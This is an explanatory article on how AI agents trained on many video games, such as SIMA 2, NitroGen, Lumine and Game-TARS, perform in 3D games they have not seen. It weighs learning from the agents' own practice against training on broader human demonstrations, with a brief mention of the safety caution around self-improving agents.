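# How AI agents trained on many video games perform in unseen 3D worlds, and whether they should learn there from their own experience

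## How an agent is trained on many games and tested in one it has never seen

An embodied agent is a program that perceives a world from inside it and acts on it. In a video game, it receives the picture on the screen and sends back key presses and mouse movements, much as a human player does. In recent years researchers have trained single agents on many 3D games at once and then tested them in a game left out of the training. General skills, such as walking to an object in view, tend to carry over. The agent often fails when it meets unfamiliar objects, menus and rules, and researchers disagree about how to fix this. Some would let it practise in the new world, some would record more people playing more games, and others would leave the trained model as it is and have the agent work the game out while playing.

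Google DeepMind tested its agent SIMA 2 in games it had never trained on, including ASKA, a Viking survival game about building a village. In *SIMA 2*, Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues (2025) describe telling the agent to find a campfire there. Its training games had campfires, but ASKA's look different. The agent wrote that it would start by looking around. When a fire came into view in the distance, it wrote "That might be a campfire. I'll go check it out", walked up to it and reported that it had found one. Its predecessor, SIMA 1, had also seen campfires in training but failed. Google DeepMind's blog post introducing the agent, also titled *SIMA 2* (2025), shows the two attempts side by side. The developers picked these clips, so they show that a learned concept can carry over to a new game, but not how often it does. SIMA 2's measured success rates in unseen games are much more modest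 than this example might suggest.

### The screen, the keys and the choice of games

SIMA 2 receives colour video frames at 720p, a standard high-definition resolution. From the history of these frames, the user's instructions and its own earlier text, it produces a short sequence of actions, which can use 96 keyboard keys, mouse clicks and small relative mouse movements. It writes the actions as text in a fixed format, and a conventional parser converts them into keyboard and mouse inputs. At any step it can also write a remark to the user, such as the campfire remarks, or a note to itself. While playing, it has no access to the game's internal data, such as coordinates or a list of nearby objects.

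Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, the paper on SIMA 1, that commercial games keep running while the agent computes its next move. A slow model therefore acts on a scene that has already changed. Julian Togelius, an NYU Tandon professor who had no part in the project, calls playing in real time from the picture alone "hard mode" (NYU Tandon, *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*). SIMA 2 also has to keep its history short to respond quickly, which limits its memory.

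Much work on games gives the agent more help than this. In October 2026, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu reported in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* that four agents had defeated the game's final boss, but those agents wrote programs that called Mineflayer, a code library for Minecraft bots. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, that such an interface can provide the inventory, the legal actions or whole navigation routines, which an agent using a keyboard and mouse must manage for itself. SIMA 2 has to find the tree in the picture, turn the camera towards it, walk up and hold the correct button. Success through a code library is good evidence that an agent can plan, but rather little evidence that it can do these things.

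Games are useful for training agents because people already play them through a screen and a keyboard, so recordings of human play can serve as training material and one interface works for every game. An agent can also fail without doing real damage, since a game can be restarted after a spaceship crashes. Abi Raad and colleagues chose games with a first-person or over-the-shoulder view, in which movement works in broadly similar ways, but varied the activities, from mining to playing as a destructive goat. However, each running copy of a commercial game needs a graphics processor, which rules out the hundreds or thousands of parallel copies that reinforcement learning research often uses. Commercial games also have no way to report whether a player has carried out an arbitrary instruction.

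Bolton and colleagues trained SIMA 2 in ten worlds, three built for research and seven commercial. They kept ASKA, Minecraft, The Gunk and a set of generated worlds out of training. They ran Minecraft through MineDojo, a research benchmark, and used 50 of its combat, harvesting and crafting tasks.

| World | What it contains | Role for SIMA 2 | Basis for judging success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction Lab | Building things from connecting blocks | Training | Game state |
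| Playhouse | A house with objects to handle, cook and paint with | Training | Game state |
| WorldLab | Physical objects, sensors and doors | Training | Game state |
| Goat Simulator 3 | A goat causing havoc under exaggerated physics | Training | Screen signals, human raters |
| Hydroneer | Digging for gold and building a mining base | Training | Screen signals, human raters |
| No Man's Sky | Survival and trade across generated planets | Training | Screen signals, human raters |
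| Satisfactory | Factory building on an alien planet | Training | Screen signals, human raters |
| Space Engineers | Mining and shipbuilding on asteroids and planets | Training | Screen signals |
| Valheim | Survival in a world based on Norse myth | Training | Screen signals, human raters |
| Wobbly Life | Paid jobs in a town, with rag-doll characters | Training | Screen signals, human raters |
| ASKA | Viking survival and village building | Held out | Screen signals |
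| Minecraft (MineDojo) | Mining, crafting and combat among blocks | Held out | Game state |
| The Gunk | Story-driven clean-up of a polluted planet | Held out | Researchers' observation |
| Genie 3 worlds | Photorealistic scenes generated on request | Held out | Researchers' observation on first entry |

### From a language model to a player

SIMA 2 is a vision-language-action model, a model pretrained on images and text and then trained to output actions. It is built on Gemini Flash-Lite, one of the smaller models in Google's Gemini family. Bolton and colleagues chose it over the more capable Gemini Pro because an agent in a running game has to respond quickly. Starting from a pretrained model gives SIMA 2 Gemini's knowledge of language and images. SIMA 1 had pretrained vision components but learned language from scratch, using the notes attached to recorded gameplay, so it could follow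 only instructions in the vocabulary of those notes.

Gemini lacks practice at controlling games with a keyboard. The agent first gets this practice through behaviour cloning, which trains it to predict the action a human took in the same situation. Each example pairs an instruction and a sequence of frames with the keys the player pressed, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to those keys. This training doesn't consider whether the player succeeded, so the agent learns from mistakes as readily as from good play unless someone filters them out. The SIMA teams did filter their recordings for quality.

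Most of the training data by volume consists of demonstrations, which are recordings of people playing together with the actions they took. Paid participants produced them in two main ways. In the first, one person played freely, then went back through the recording to describe what they had been doing. This yields varied, natural play, but the descriptions are written in hindsight, so a player who wandered towards a lake and then fished may label the whole stretch "go fishing". In the second, a "Setter" watched the screen and gave live instructions to a "Solver", who carried them out at the controls. The instruction always comes before the action and causes it, which is the relation the agent has to learn. Participants also played short set tasks, such as crafting a stone axe from a given saved game. Most of the recordings were then cut down to short spans, each with one instruction.

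Bolton and colleagues mixed gameplay with non-gameplay material from Gemini's ordinary training. They found the mixture crucial to preserving the model's ability to reason, converse and interpret images, which training on key presses alone can weaken.

A recording of someone playing contains no written thoughts. To connect Gemini's reasoning with the new motor skills, the team selected a fairly small number of good examples from all the training games and had Gemini Pro write reasoning and dialogue for each, consistent with what the player saw on screen. This "bridge" data includes examples of correcting an error, following a chain of instructions and relying on memory. It also includes stretches of doing nothing, so that the agent learns to stand still once a task is complete. The agent's habit of narrating a search for a campfire very probably comes from this data. Gemini Pro wrote the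 thoughts to fit someone else's actions, so they are plausible reasons but may not be what the player was thinking.

The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains on its own attempts and the training favours those that earned a higher reward. It needs tasks whose completion a program can check. Bolton and colleagues defined each task as a starting game state, an instruction and a verification function, which is code that checks whether the agent did what the instruction asked. Contractors explored from random game states and suggested tasks that could be done from there. The team also ran the verification functions over the human recordings to find moments when someone had completed something, and paired each with a game state from shortly before. They discarded tasks that a human could not finish within the time limit. The agent also earned rewards for correctly answering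 questions about the scene and, in some tasks, extra rewards for following instructions closely.

This stage used only the training games, not ASKA or MineDojo. Extending it to a new game would take labour, because people write the checks for commercial games by hand. SIMA 2 later practised in ASKA, starting from the finished agent described here, with Gemini models replacing both the contractors and the hand-written checks.

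### How new is an unseen game?

Every SIMA 2 test starts from a saved game that is not in the training data, even in games the agent trained on. In those games, only the starting state is new. The character may be in a different place with different things in its pack, but the map, menus, items and controls are the same as in training.

The instruction can also be new. Told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", SIMA 2 reasoned in writing that the user meant the red one down the street. The difficulty in such cases is understanding the instruction, and Gemini supplies most of that ability. For example, the agent also follows instructions in French, German and Mandarin Chinese, though its gameplay data were entirely in English.

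Some objects in an unseen game are familiar things that look different, while others are new to the agent. ASKA's campfire is a familiar object with a new look, and an agent that recognises it already knows how to walk to it. Bolton and colleagues treat ASKA's rain collector as a novel object. Its name gives some help, but the agent must match that name to a shape it has never had to act on, and if the task involves more than walking up to the collector, the agent must also find out how it works.

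A held-out environment is a whole game or world that was left out of the agent's gameplay training. Its visuals, menus and game mechanics (the rules that link actions to their effects) may all differ from those of the training games. In The Gunk, for instance, the player holds down the left mouse button to suck up the slime that covers the planet, a mechanic that no training game has. But Abi Raad and colleagues note that colours mean the same thing in every game and that most games use the left mouse button to grab or interact. ASKA also shares gathering, crafting, building and fighting with the training games, and one of those games, Valheim, is itself a survival game with a Norse setting. ASKA is a fair test of transfer to another title, but calling it "entirely new" overstates the difference. The Gunk, which is dark in appearance and driven by a story, differs more from the training games.

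Genie 3 is a model that generates an explorable scene from a text description or an image and responds to the keyboard in real time. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced its successor in October 2026. SIMA 2 was tested in photorealistic towns and landscapes generated by Genie 3, although it had learned to act only in games and research environments. Of all the test worlds, these look the least like its training environments, but the tasks mainly involve going to a named place and rarely require crafting menus or unfamiliar mechanics. Gemini's pretraining data presumably also included many pictures of streets and forests. A world can therefore be less demanding than ASKA even if it looks less familiar to the agent.

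These degrees are therefore not ordered by difficulty. Luo and colleagues make the same point about their own categories, since a new mode within one game can change the rules substantially, while two different titles may share controls and goals. They propose asking instead which ability has to transfer. It may be recognition under a changed appearance, control (whether a key press still has its intended effect and timing), or reasoning about changed rules. The campfire clip tests recognition and some ordinary walking, but it provides almost no evidence about reasoning over changed rules.

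A zero-shot test puts the agent in a new setting with no further training there. A test on a game left out of the main training is not zero-shot if the agent trains on that game before the test. In one experiment with *NitroGen* (2026), an agent trained on gameplay video from the internet, researchers left a game out of the main training and then trained the agent further on a limited amount of data from that game. This measures how much broad earlier training speeds up learning, rather than how well the agent plays a new game without further training.

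A model may already be familiar with a game that was held out of its gameplay training. SIMA 1's vision components had processed images from some of the games held out for its zero-shot tests, and Abi Raad and colleagues call only the Goat Simulator 3 test unconfounded. The overlap is wider and harder to trace with a general model such as Gemini. There are many Minecraft guides, wikis and videos online, so SIMA 2 could know roughly what a zombie looks like or what a pickaxe is for without ever having played the game. Bolton and colleagues acknowledge this and treat Minecraft as a test of how far the agent can act on that knowledge. They chose ASKA partly because it entered early access only in June 2024, so Gemini's training data should include much less about it, though the game had been on sale for well over a year when SIMA 2 appeared.

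Luo and colleagues describe one way to measure such background knowledge. SpireBench, a benchmark built on the card game Slay the Spire, renames every term in the game but keeps the rules. Comparing results with the original and new names shows that the models' performance depends partly on what they had already learned about the game. A similar test for a 3D game would also have to disguise how the game looks, which is much harder.

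### Who decides that the agent succeeded

Testing the agent requires having it play and judging the result. Abi Raad and colleagues also measured how well the agent predicted human actions in recordings it had not trained on. Beyond the most basic skills, they found at most a weak relation between the accuracy of these predictions and how well the agent played.

Where researchers control the environment, a program can read the game state directly and check whether the cube is in the air or the wood is in the inventory. This is the most reliable method, and it allows strict tests. In SIMA 1's research environments, touching a decoy object meant immediate failure, even if the agent then did the right thing. But the method works only for goals that the environment records. No variable tracks whether an agent has followed an instruction like "Make a pile of rocks to mark this spot", and commercial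 games generally don't give outside programs access to their variables.

For commercial games, the teams used the screen to judge whether the agent had succeeded. Software reads the pop-ups and menus that announce events such as collecting a resource, and other checks look at pixel colours or the keys the agent pressed. These checks take few resources to run and don't depend on human judgment. But they miss anything the screen doesn't show, and some games display little text. They can also count an accident as a success, since an agent moving through menus by mistake may briefly trigger the right text. SIMA 2's evaluation guards against this by requiring, where applicable, that the text stay up for several seconds, and in some tasks by limiting how many actions the agent may take after finishing.

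For the rest, five human raters independently watch each video and decide whether the agent followed the instruction. They can judge nearly any instruction, but this takes time and money, and they disagree over ambiguous ones. The results also depend on the rules the raters are given. SIMA 1's raters had to fail any attempt that began with irrelevant actions, even if it ended well. Under that rule, experienced players failed some tasks in No Man's Sky, in one case because the player opened the starship menu before recharging a mining tool.

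All of these methods can give misleading results when the scene itself suggests the task. An agent facing a knife, a chopping board and a carrot may cut the carrot without using the instruction. Abi Raad and colleagues therefore argue for starting states that allow several actions, ideally with several instructions tried from the same state.

SIMA 2 has success rates on first entry for only two of its held-out worlds, ASKA and Minecraft. The ASKA rates are based on signals on the screen and the Minecraft rates on the game state, and the two games have different sets of tasks, so a gap between the percentages does not by itself mean that one game is harder for the agent.

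## The case for learning from the agent's own experience

SIMA 2 succeeds more often than SIMA 1 in ASKA and Minecraft, but it still fails many tasks there. Its developers take this as a reason to let the agent practise in a new world and train on the results. Someone who prefers recording more human play, or leaving the trained model unchanged, can accept the early steps of their argument in *SIMA 2* and reject the conclusion.

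General skills carry over to a new game, but Bolton and colleagues suggest that zero-shot transfer "only goes so far" and that it may be unreasonable to expect an agent to handle new objects or mechanics straight away. For example, an agent can't learn from Valheim which button puts out a fire in ASKA. If ASKA doesn't show the button, even an agent that reads the screen perfectly has to find it by trial and error.

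People also have to learn a new game by playing it. For a human baseline, the team recruited people who played video games but had never played ASKA or Minecraft. They picked up a game's mechanics and layout within two or three tasks, so the team counted only their first attempts. So it seems fair to expect an agent to need some experience of a game too. But the newcomers learned while they played, without a separate round of training, so their example supports adaptation during play at least as much as it supports retraining.

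Bolton and colleagues want agents to improve from their own attempts instead of from more human demonstrations. Their unstated premise is that people would otherwise have to record new demonstrations for each new world. That would be expensive, since the team would have to repeat the paid recording, labelling and filtering every time. A model like Genie 3 makes the problem worse, because it can generate new worlds far faster than people can record themselves playing in them.

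The argument depends mostly on this premise, which is open to dispute. If recordings from enough different games taught an agent to cope with almost any new one, nobody would need to record more for each game. An agent that could work out a new mechanic during play would need neither more recordings nor retraining. Weak results when an agent first enters a new game show that something is missing, but the remedy could be more varied recordings, adaptation during play, or retraining on the agent's own experience.

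### The wider argument for experience

The SIMA 2 team cites *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), which makes a broader case for learning from experience. David Silver worked on the Go programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton co-wrote a well-known textbook on reinforcement learning. They accept that imitating people can make a system competent at many things, but doubt that it can take a system much further, partly because developers have already used most of the best human data, and partly because that data can't include discoveries nobody has made yet.

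Their alternative is experience, the data an agent generates by interacting with its environment. A fixed dataset stops being useful once the agent has outgrown it, but the agent's own attempts change as it improves. Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that writes formal mathematical proofs. It started from about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with software that checks each proof.

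Only part of this argument applies to SIMA 2. The worry about a ceiling on performance matters most when the aim is to outperform people, and many people can already put out a campfire in ASKA. SIMA 2's developers need only a source of relevant practice in a world where they have no recordings. The point about outgrowing a dataset applies more directly. An agent that already chops wood well gains little from another recording of someone chopping wood, but a practising agent can spend its time on whatever it still gets wrong.

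Silver and Sutton also want the reward to reflect an action's consequences rather than human "prejudgement", in which an expert rates the action without seeing what it leads to. They call a reward grounded if it comes from someone who ate a cake and reported how it tasted, but not if it comes from an expert who only approved the recipe. An agent trained on the expert's approval can never learn to use a good recipe that the expert underrates.

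Board games made this easy because their rules decide who has won. An open-world game in which the agent follows instructions in ordinary language has no such built-in reward. Bolton and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning research had until recently mostly avoided the questions of which task the agent should attempt in such a game and how to tell whether it is making progress. Their method uses Gemini to choose the tasks and judge the agent's progress.

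This idea draws on an older ambition, open-ended learning, in which a system keeps finding new things to learn without a fixed end point. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) observes that learned components have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones in machine learning, and proposes extending this to everything needed for general AI, including the environments in which an agent learns. Clune considers creating those environments automatically the hardest and least studied part. The main evidence that such a process can work is Darwinian evolution, which produced human minds from simple beginnings but used an enormous amount of computation.

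Clune also co-wrote the SIMA 2 paper, which presents practice in Genie 3 worlds as a first step towards this goal, with one model generating the worlds and another proposing tasks in them. The worlds keep getting better, and Hadsell and colleagues list more advanced physics and natural human motion among the features of Genie 4. But an agent with an endless supply of worlds won't necessarily keep learning. The Genie 3 tasks mainly involved navigation, and an agent that only practises walking to objects may learn little else, however many worlds it visits.

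### How the practice loop works

Gemini models fill three roles in the loop. A task setter proposes a task, SIMA 2 attempts it in the game, and a reward model scores the recorded attempt. The table compares this loop with SIMA 2's earlier reinforcement learning.

| | Earlier reinforcement learning | Practice in a new world |
|---|---|---|
| Where | Training games and research environments | ASKA and Genie 3 worlds |
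| Source of tasks | Contractors' suggestions and moments from human recordings | A fixed list written by people, or the task setter |
| Judge of success | A verification function for each task | The reward model, for any task |
| Use of the result | Reinforcement learning on the agent's attempts | Further training on scored attempts, with no published update rule |

The team prompts the task setter to give instructions that the agent can probably carry out from its current position in the game, such as "chop down the tree" when the agent is beside a tree. The task setter works alongside the agent in a running copy of the game, so it can change the task as the situation changes. The team can also use the prompt to choose what kind of practice the agent gets. In one ASKA experiment, they told the task setter to focus on skills that help a player progress, such as gathering, crafting, building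 and using menus.

Task difficulty matters because the agent learns from differences between its attempts. If a task is much too hard, every attempt fails in much the same way, and the agent can't tell from the scores which attempts were better. If it is too easy, the agent has little left to improve.

Once it has a task, the agent plays as usual. The reward model then scores the video from 0 to 100 against a written rubric. The agent earns marks for completing the task and for being direct, so it scores lower if it wanders or opens irrelevant menus on the way. A score of 50 or more counts as success. The reward model doesn't need access to the game's internal variables, so the same method can work in ASKA and in a generated world.

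The rubric is based on human judgement. People compared pairs of recorded attempts and picked the one that better carried out the instruction. The team then adjusted the reward model's prompt until its scores agreed with these preferences on a small set of recordings. After that, Gemini could score as many attempts as the team wanted to run.

This reward only partly meets Silver and Sutton's standard for being grounded. The reward model judges what happened in the game, as a person judges a cake after eating it. But its rubric is fitted to human preferences, so it may give a low score to an unusual method that looks like wandering, even if the method works well. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) distinguishes between learning from a model's own judgements and learning that depends on what happens after the agent acts. SIMA 2's loop combines the two, because a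 Gemini model scores what the agent does in the game.

The scored attempts become training data for the next version of the agent, according to Google DeepMind's announcement, also titled *SIMA 2*. That version then plays and adds its own attempts to the data. The scores also influence which tasks come next. SIMA 2 at first struggled with ASKA's crafting menu, which is quite unlike the menus in its training games, so the task setter gave it more crafting practice. The task setter can also track performance within a session and look for tasks on which the agent is likely to make progress.

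### What the developers leave out

Bolton and colleagues don't explain how the scores change the model. Suppose three attempts at a task score 80, 45 and 10. The team could throw away the two below 50 and train the agent to imitate the remaining one, which would be behaviour cloning on its own best play. It could keep all three and give the better ones more weight. Or it could use a form of reinforcement learning that also makes the actions in the worst attempt less likely. These methods may learn at different speeds and fail in different ways, so another laboratory could follow the published description and get different results.

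The paper also doesn't report how much experience the agent needed, in attempts or hours of play. This is a serious gap because the argument rests partly on the cost of human demonstrations. Practice costs money too, since it takes graphics processors to run the game and more computation to run three models. Without knowing how much the agent practised, readers can't tell whether this was cheaper than paying people to play ASKA.

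A comparable loop for robots shows what a fuller description looks like. Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, freeze one copy of their model to act as the judge while a second copy practises. After each action, the frozen copy estimates how much closer the robot has come to its goal, and this estimate is the reward *r* for that step. When the attempt ends, each action receives a return, which adds up the rewards that followed it:

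*R*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + … (until the end of the attempt)

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9 and only the third action earns a reward, of 1, then the first action gets a return of 0.81 as credit for the success two steps later. A standard method called REINFORCE then adjusts the model, pushing it more strongly to repeat actions with larger returns. SIMA 2's reward model gives one score to a whole video, and the paper doesn't say how, or whether, the training divides that score among the many key presses.

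### One task, from proposal to training

"Extinguish the campfire" is on the fixed list of ASKA tasks that the team used to measure improvement separately from the task setter's choices. The task setter's proposal and the scores in the round below are therefore made up for illustration, but the steps follow the published method.

Suppose the agent's character is standing near a burning campfire and the task setter proposes putting it out, which is feasible from there. SIMA 2 can already recognise a campfire in ASKA and walk to it, so it only has to learn how to put the fire out. On one attempt, it reaches the fire, opens an unrelated menu and runs out of time. The reward model might give this 25, since the agent went to the right object but the fire is still burning. On another, it tries several keys until one puts the fire out, which might earn 60 because it pressed wrong keys first. On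 a third, it walks up, presses the right key and stops, and scores 90.

All three recordings go into the bank with their scores. If training favours the better ones, the next version of the agent is more likely to press that key when it sees a campfire and receives this instruction. The team repeats the process until the agent reliably scores above 50, and the task setter can then set tasks the agent does badly, such as crafting. In the actual experiment, SIMA 2 learned to extinguish the campfire after several rounds of training.

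The second attempt matters most because, until the agent happens to put the fire out, the bank contains no example of how to do it, and training can at most make the agent better at walking up to fires. Gemini's general knowledge narrows the search, because a player who wants to put out a fire will probably try the "interact" key before opening the map. A mechanic that requires a long and unlikely sequence of actions would be much harder to discover this way, even with many attempts.

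Training has one clear advantage over adapting during play. It changes the model's weights, so the agent still has the skill in its next session and doesn't have to keep a note about campfires in its short memory.

### Human play comes first

The practice loop starts with a capable agent, already trained on human recordings and by reinforcement learning in other games. Bolton and colleagues write that it improved purely from self-generated experience, but this describes only its training in ASKA. Their measurements suggest that the earlier training matters a great deal. Without any gameplay training, Gemini Flash-Lite completed only 3.2% of the automatically checked tasks in the ten training worlds, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%. A loop that started from either model would have had very few successes to learn from.

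So the SIMA 2 argument is a reason to add the agent's own practice after broad training on human play, not a reason to skip that training. AlphaProof was trained in the same order, first on human proofs and then on its own. Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, has a more radical aim. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement from the investment firm Sequoia, Huang and Lin describe a system that would discover everything through its own experience, including basic motor skills, with no pre-training. SIMA 2's results can't support that idea, because the agent had already trained on human play before it began practising.

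The term "self-improvement" can also suggest more than SIMA 2's loop does. In *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, a survey that includes SIMA 2, Dong, Xia and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from recursive self-improvement, in which the improved agent also improves the process that trains it, such as the task generator or the reward code. They would consider recursive self-improvement shown only if the changed process produced better improvements than the old one. SIMA 2's loop improves the player, but the SIMA 2 paper describes no training of the task setter or the reward model.

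Even so, Google DeepMind says that SIMA 2's ability to improve itself calls for particular care, though it doesn't name a specific danger. It released SIMA 2 as a limited research preview to a small group of academics and game developers to gather feedback and learn more about the risks. Silver and Sutton describe two risks of agents that learn from experience in general. Agents that pursue long-term goals on their own give people fewer opportunities to step in, and agents that move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. They also argue that developers can correct a badly chosen reward as problems appear, and that the slow pace of the physical world limits how fast such agents can improve. This second safeguard is weaker in games, because developers can restart a virtual world at will and run several copies at once.

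## The case for more and broader human demonstrations

An agent could rely on recordings of people playing other games instead of practicing in each new world. On this view, enough recordings can prepare it for a game it has never seen. SIMA 2 learned to act in ten worlds, a tiny sample of the games people play, so its failures in ASKA and Minecraft may come from that narrow sample rather than from a limit on what an agent can learn by imitation.

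The argument relies on games having much in common. Designers reuse conventions so that players can get going quickly. The W key moves the character forward, a marker shows where to go next, and a prompt beside an object names the key that operates it. Even an odd mechanic often has a precedent. None of SIMA 2's training games lets the player suck up slime as The Gunk does, but Slime Rancher, a game about farming slimes, gives the player a vacuum gun. An agent trained on a thousand games would rarely meet a mechanic that none of them contained, so it could treat a new game much as an experienced player does, as a mixture of familiar parts. Nor would anyone have to record play in each world that Genie 3 generates, if all of those worlds consist of things the agent already knows.

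Language models are the best precedent for this view. They became general by training on an enormous range of text, and nobody retrains them for each new topic. *NitroGen*, an NVIDIA-led paper, argues that game-playing agents have lagged because no comparable collection of recorded actions existed.

If the view is right, an agent should do worse in new games that are less like its training games, and training on more games should help it even in games it wasn't trained on. There is some evidence for both claims, though it is weaker for the second.

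### How the recordings became cheap

Behaviour cloning needs a record of the buttons the player pressed, which ordinary gameplay videos don't show. NitroGen's developers noticed that some players show their button presses in a corner of the video, on a small picture of a gamepad whose buttons light up as they are pressed. The habit began among speedrunners, who try to finish games as fast as possible, and has since spread to casual players.

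The team collected 71,000 hours of such videos from 818 creators. For each video, a program compares 25 frames with about 300 pictures of common controllers to find the gamepad, which may be small, half transparent or blurred by compression. A model then identifies which buttons are lit and where each joystick sits on an 11-by-11 grid. The team trained this model on eight million artificial examples, made by pasting gamepads with random buttons lit over game footage, so nobody had to label real videos by hand.

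To check the readings, the team recorded six games along with the true inputs. Button readings were 96% accurate, and joystick readings had an R² of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. The button figure probably slightly overstates accuracy, since most buttons are unpressed at any given moment. The overlay also lags slightly behind the play, and players remap their controls, so the same button can do different things in two videos of one game.

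The team then removed stretches in which the player was idle more than half the time, because a model trained on all the footage did nothing too often. That left about 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games. The team covered the gamepad shown in the remaining footage so that the model couldn't learn to read the player's inputs from it.

Hired players could hardly match this scale, but the hours are spread less evenly than the number of games suggests. The fifteen games with more than 1,000 hours each supply over a third of the total. Action role-playing games, in which the player fights while developing a character, account for 34.9% of the hours, and platformers, which are mostly about jumping between ledges, account for 18.4%.

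### What NitroGen learned from them

NitroGen's model looks at a single frame, shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels, and produces the next 16 gamepad actions. The training method, called flow matching, takes the sequence of actions *a* that a player really performed and a sequence ε of random numbers, and mixes them:

*x* = (1 − *m*)ε + *m*·*a*

Here *m* runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the player's actions). The model receives *x*, *m* and the frame, and learns to predict *a* − ε, the direction from the noise to the player's actions. During play, the model starts from fresh noise and takes 16 small steps in the direction it predicts. Different noise can lead to different actions, which suits human data because players can act differently in the same situation. If half of them go round a tree to the left and half to the right, a model that learned the average would walk into the tree.

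Giving the agent more past frames did not help, perhaps because the current scene in an action game usually shows what to do next. The resulting agent reacts quickly but can't plan far ahead or follow instructions in words. Its developers admit this and offer the model as a foundation to which others can add language and reinforcement learning.

They tested the model on 30 tasks in ten games, half of them 3D. It had five attempts at each task, and people judged the results. Their software froze the game while the model computed, so it never had to keep up in real time. The model completed tasks in games of very different styles. It did about as well in games that generate new levels each time as in games with fixed layouts, which it might have memorised. This suggests that it had learned to play rather than just replaying what it had seen.

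However, the team did not hold any games out of training for this test, and in its experiments with held-out games the agent trained on the new game before the test. NitroGen shows that broad data can be cheap, but not that such data prepare an agent to play a new game without first training on it.

The overlay data are also scarcest where SIMA 2 needs them most. Because the overlays show gamepads, the collection has relatively little from keyboard-only games or games that involve complex manipulation. NitroGen's developers expect this to limit the agent in strategy and simulation games. ASKA's crafting menu, which SIMA 2 struggled with at first, may be closer to those games than to combat. Someone could presumably collect keyboard recordings in a similar way, but this dataset covers less of gaming than its count of 1,000 games suggests.

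### How far one game can carry an agent

Lumine, an agent from the Chinese company ByteDance, was trained on almost the opposite kind of data, a great deal of play from one game. *Lumine* (2025) reports that the team hired people to play Genshin Impact, an open-world action role-playing game, using only its first region, Mondstadt, and kept 1,731 of the 2,424 hours recorded. Labels are the expensive part of such data, so the team added instructions to only about 200 hours and written reasoning to 15. The rest pairs pictures with key presses. The agent is built on Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model for images and text. It processes the screen five times a second and plays in real time.

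The agent could pick up objects after training on less than 100 hours of recorded play, and could fight and use menus reliably after about 1,000. It learned the mechanics of the game's puzzles much later and never fully mastered them, partly because each puzzle appears so rarely in ordinary play. This makes it hard to cover game mechanics by recording more play, since a thousand hours of video may contain only a few minutes of a particular mechanic.

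The team then ran Lumine, without further training or changes to its prompt, in three games that resemble Genshin Impact to different degrees.

Wuthering Waves is the most similar to Genshin Impact, with comparable controls and combat. Lumine finished the game's first two story missions in 107 minutes, while five experienced players who were new to the game averaged 101. The game came out after the data for Qwen2-VL was gathered, so the agent's training data probably included nothing about it. The agent made some mistakes, such as reading the on-screen prompt for the F key as an E, which triggered an attack, and calling the monsters by Genshin Impact names.

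Honkai: Star Rail has similar menus, but its characters take turns to fight and can't jump. Lumine finished the first chapter in seven hours, compared with 4.7 for new human players. It kept trying to jump across gaps towards its destination and ran into an invisible wall. It hadn't learned that some attacks require choosing a target, and got through many fights because the keys it had learned in Genshin Impact happened to do something useful. The final boss defeated its whole team several times before Lumine lowered the difficulty and narrowly won.

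In Black Myth: Wukong, a harder game with realistic graphics, Lumine could walk and fight but couldn't complete longer tasks. The game hides the health bar and other indicators while the player explores, so Lumine mistook exploration for a cutscene and waited for it to end. It also lacked the knowledge to restore its health.

Performance fell as the games became less like Genshin Impact, as one would expect if the agent needed broader data. The errors fit that explanation too. An agent that tries to jump across gaps in a game without jumping has learned a habit from one game, and recordings from a second or third game might have taught it that the habit doesn't always work. But the evidence comes from only three games, which the team picked by hand. SIMA 2's developers would also expect this pattern, since they agree that familiar skills transfer and unfamiliar rules don't.

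### Training on a hundred games and more

Game-TARS, another ByteDance agent, is a more direct test of whether other games help. *Game-TARS* (2025) reports training on about 20,000 hours of play and some 500 games in all. For part of the data, players spoke their thoughts aloud as they played, so the agent learned from the players' own reasoning, whereas SIMA 2 learned from reasoning that Gemini wrote afterwards.

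Adding training data from other games raised the agent's success rate in Minecraft from 42% to 65%. Adding general image-and-text data and recordings of other computer work raised it to 72%. The team links this to the "Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton's argument that simple, general methods win in the long run as computation grows, so both sides of the dispute over practice now draw on Sutton's ideas. The gain is large, but the agent had trained on plenty of Minecraft, so the experiment shows only that other games make an agent better at a game it already knows. The experiment also doesn't compare the added games with an equal amount of extra Minecraft play, so the benefit might come from the quantity of data rather than its variety.

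The team tested Game-TARS on four unseen browser games from the website Poki, which involved racing to a checkpoint, jumping through levels, running along an endless path and flying an aeroplane. It scored higher than human newcomers in the jumping and flying games. It also beat general-purpose models of the time, including GPT-5, on nearly all of the four maps in ViZDoom, a research version of the shooter Doom.

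The browser tests made things easier for the agent in several ways. The game paused while the model computed, and the prompt explained the basic rules and controls, so the agent didn't have to discover them. Two of the four tests lasted only 20 seconds. The team reported the agent's best result from at least five runs, but the newcomers' scores were also their best, so the comparison is fair in that respect.

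The most impressive results come from Lumine's successor, published in December 2026. *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) reports training on over 10,000 hours of gameplay from 134 games, or roughly 75 hours per game. Lumine could look back over only four seconds of play, so it would start a detour round a wall, forget why and walk back to the wall. Lumine 2 keeps the last 24 seconds as a recent history and several minutes as an "episodic" one. It runs in real time on a single consumer graphics card, which also runs the game.

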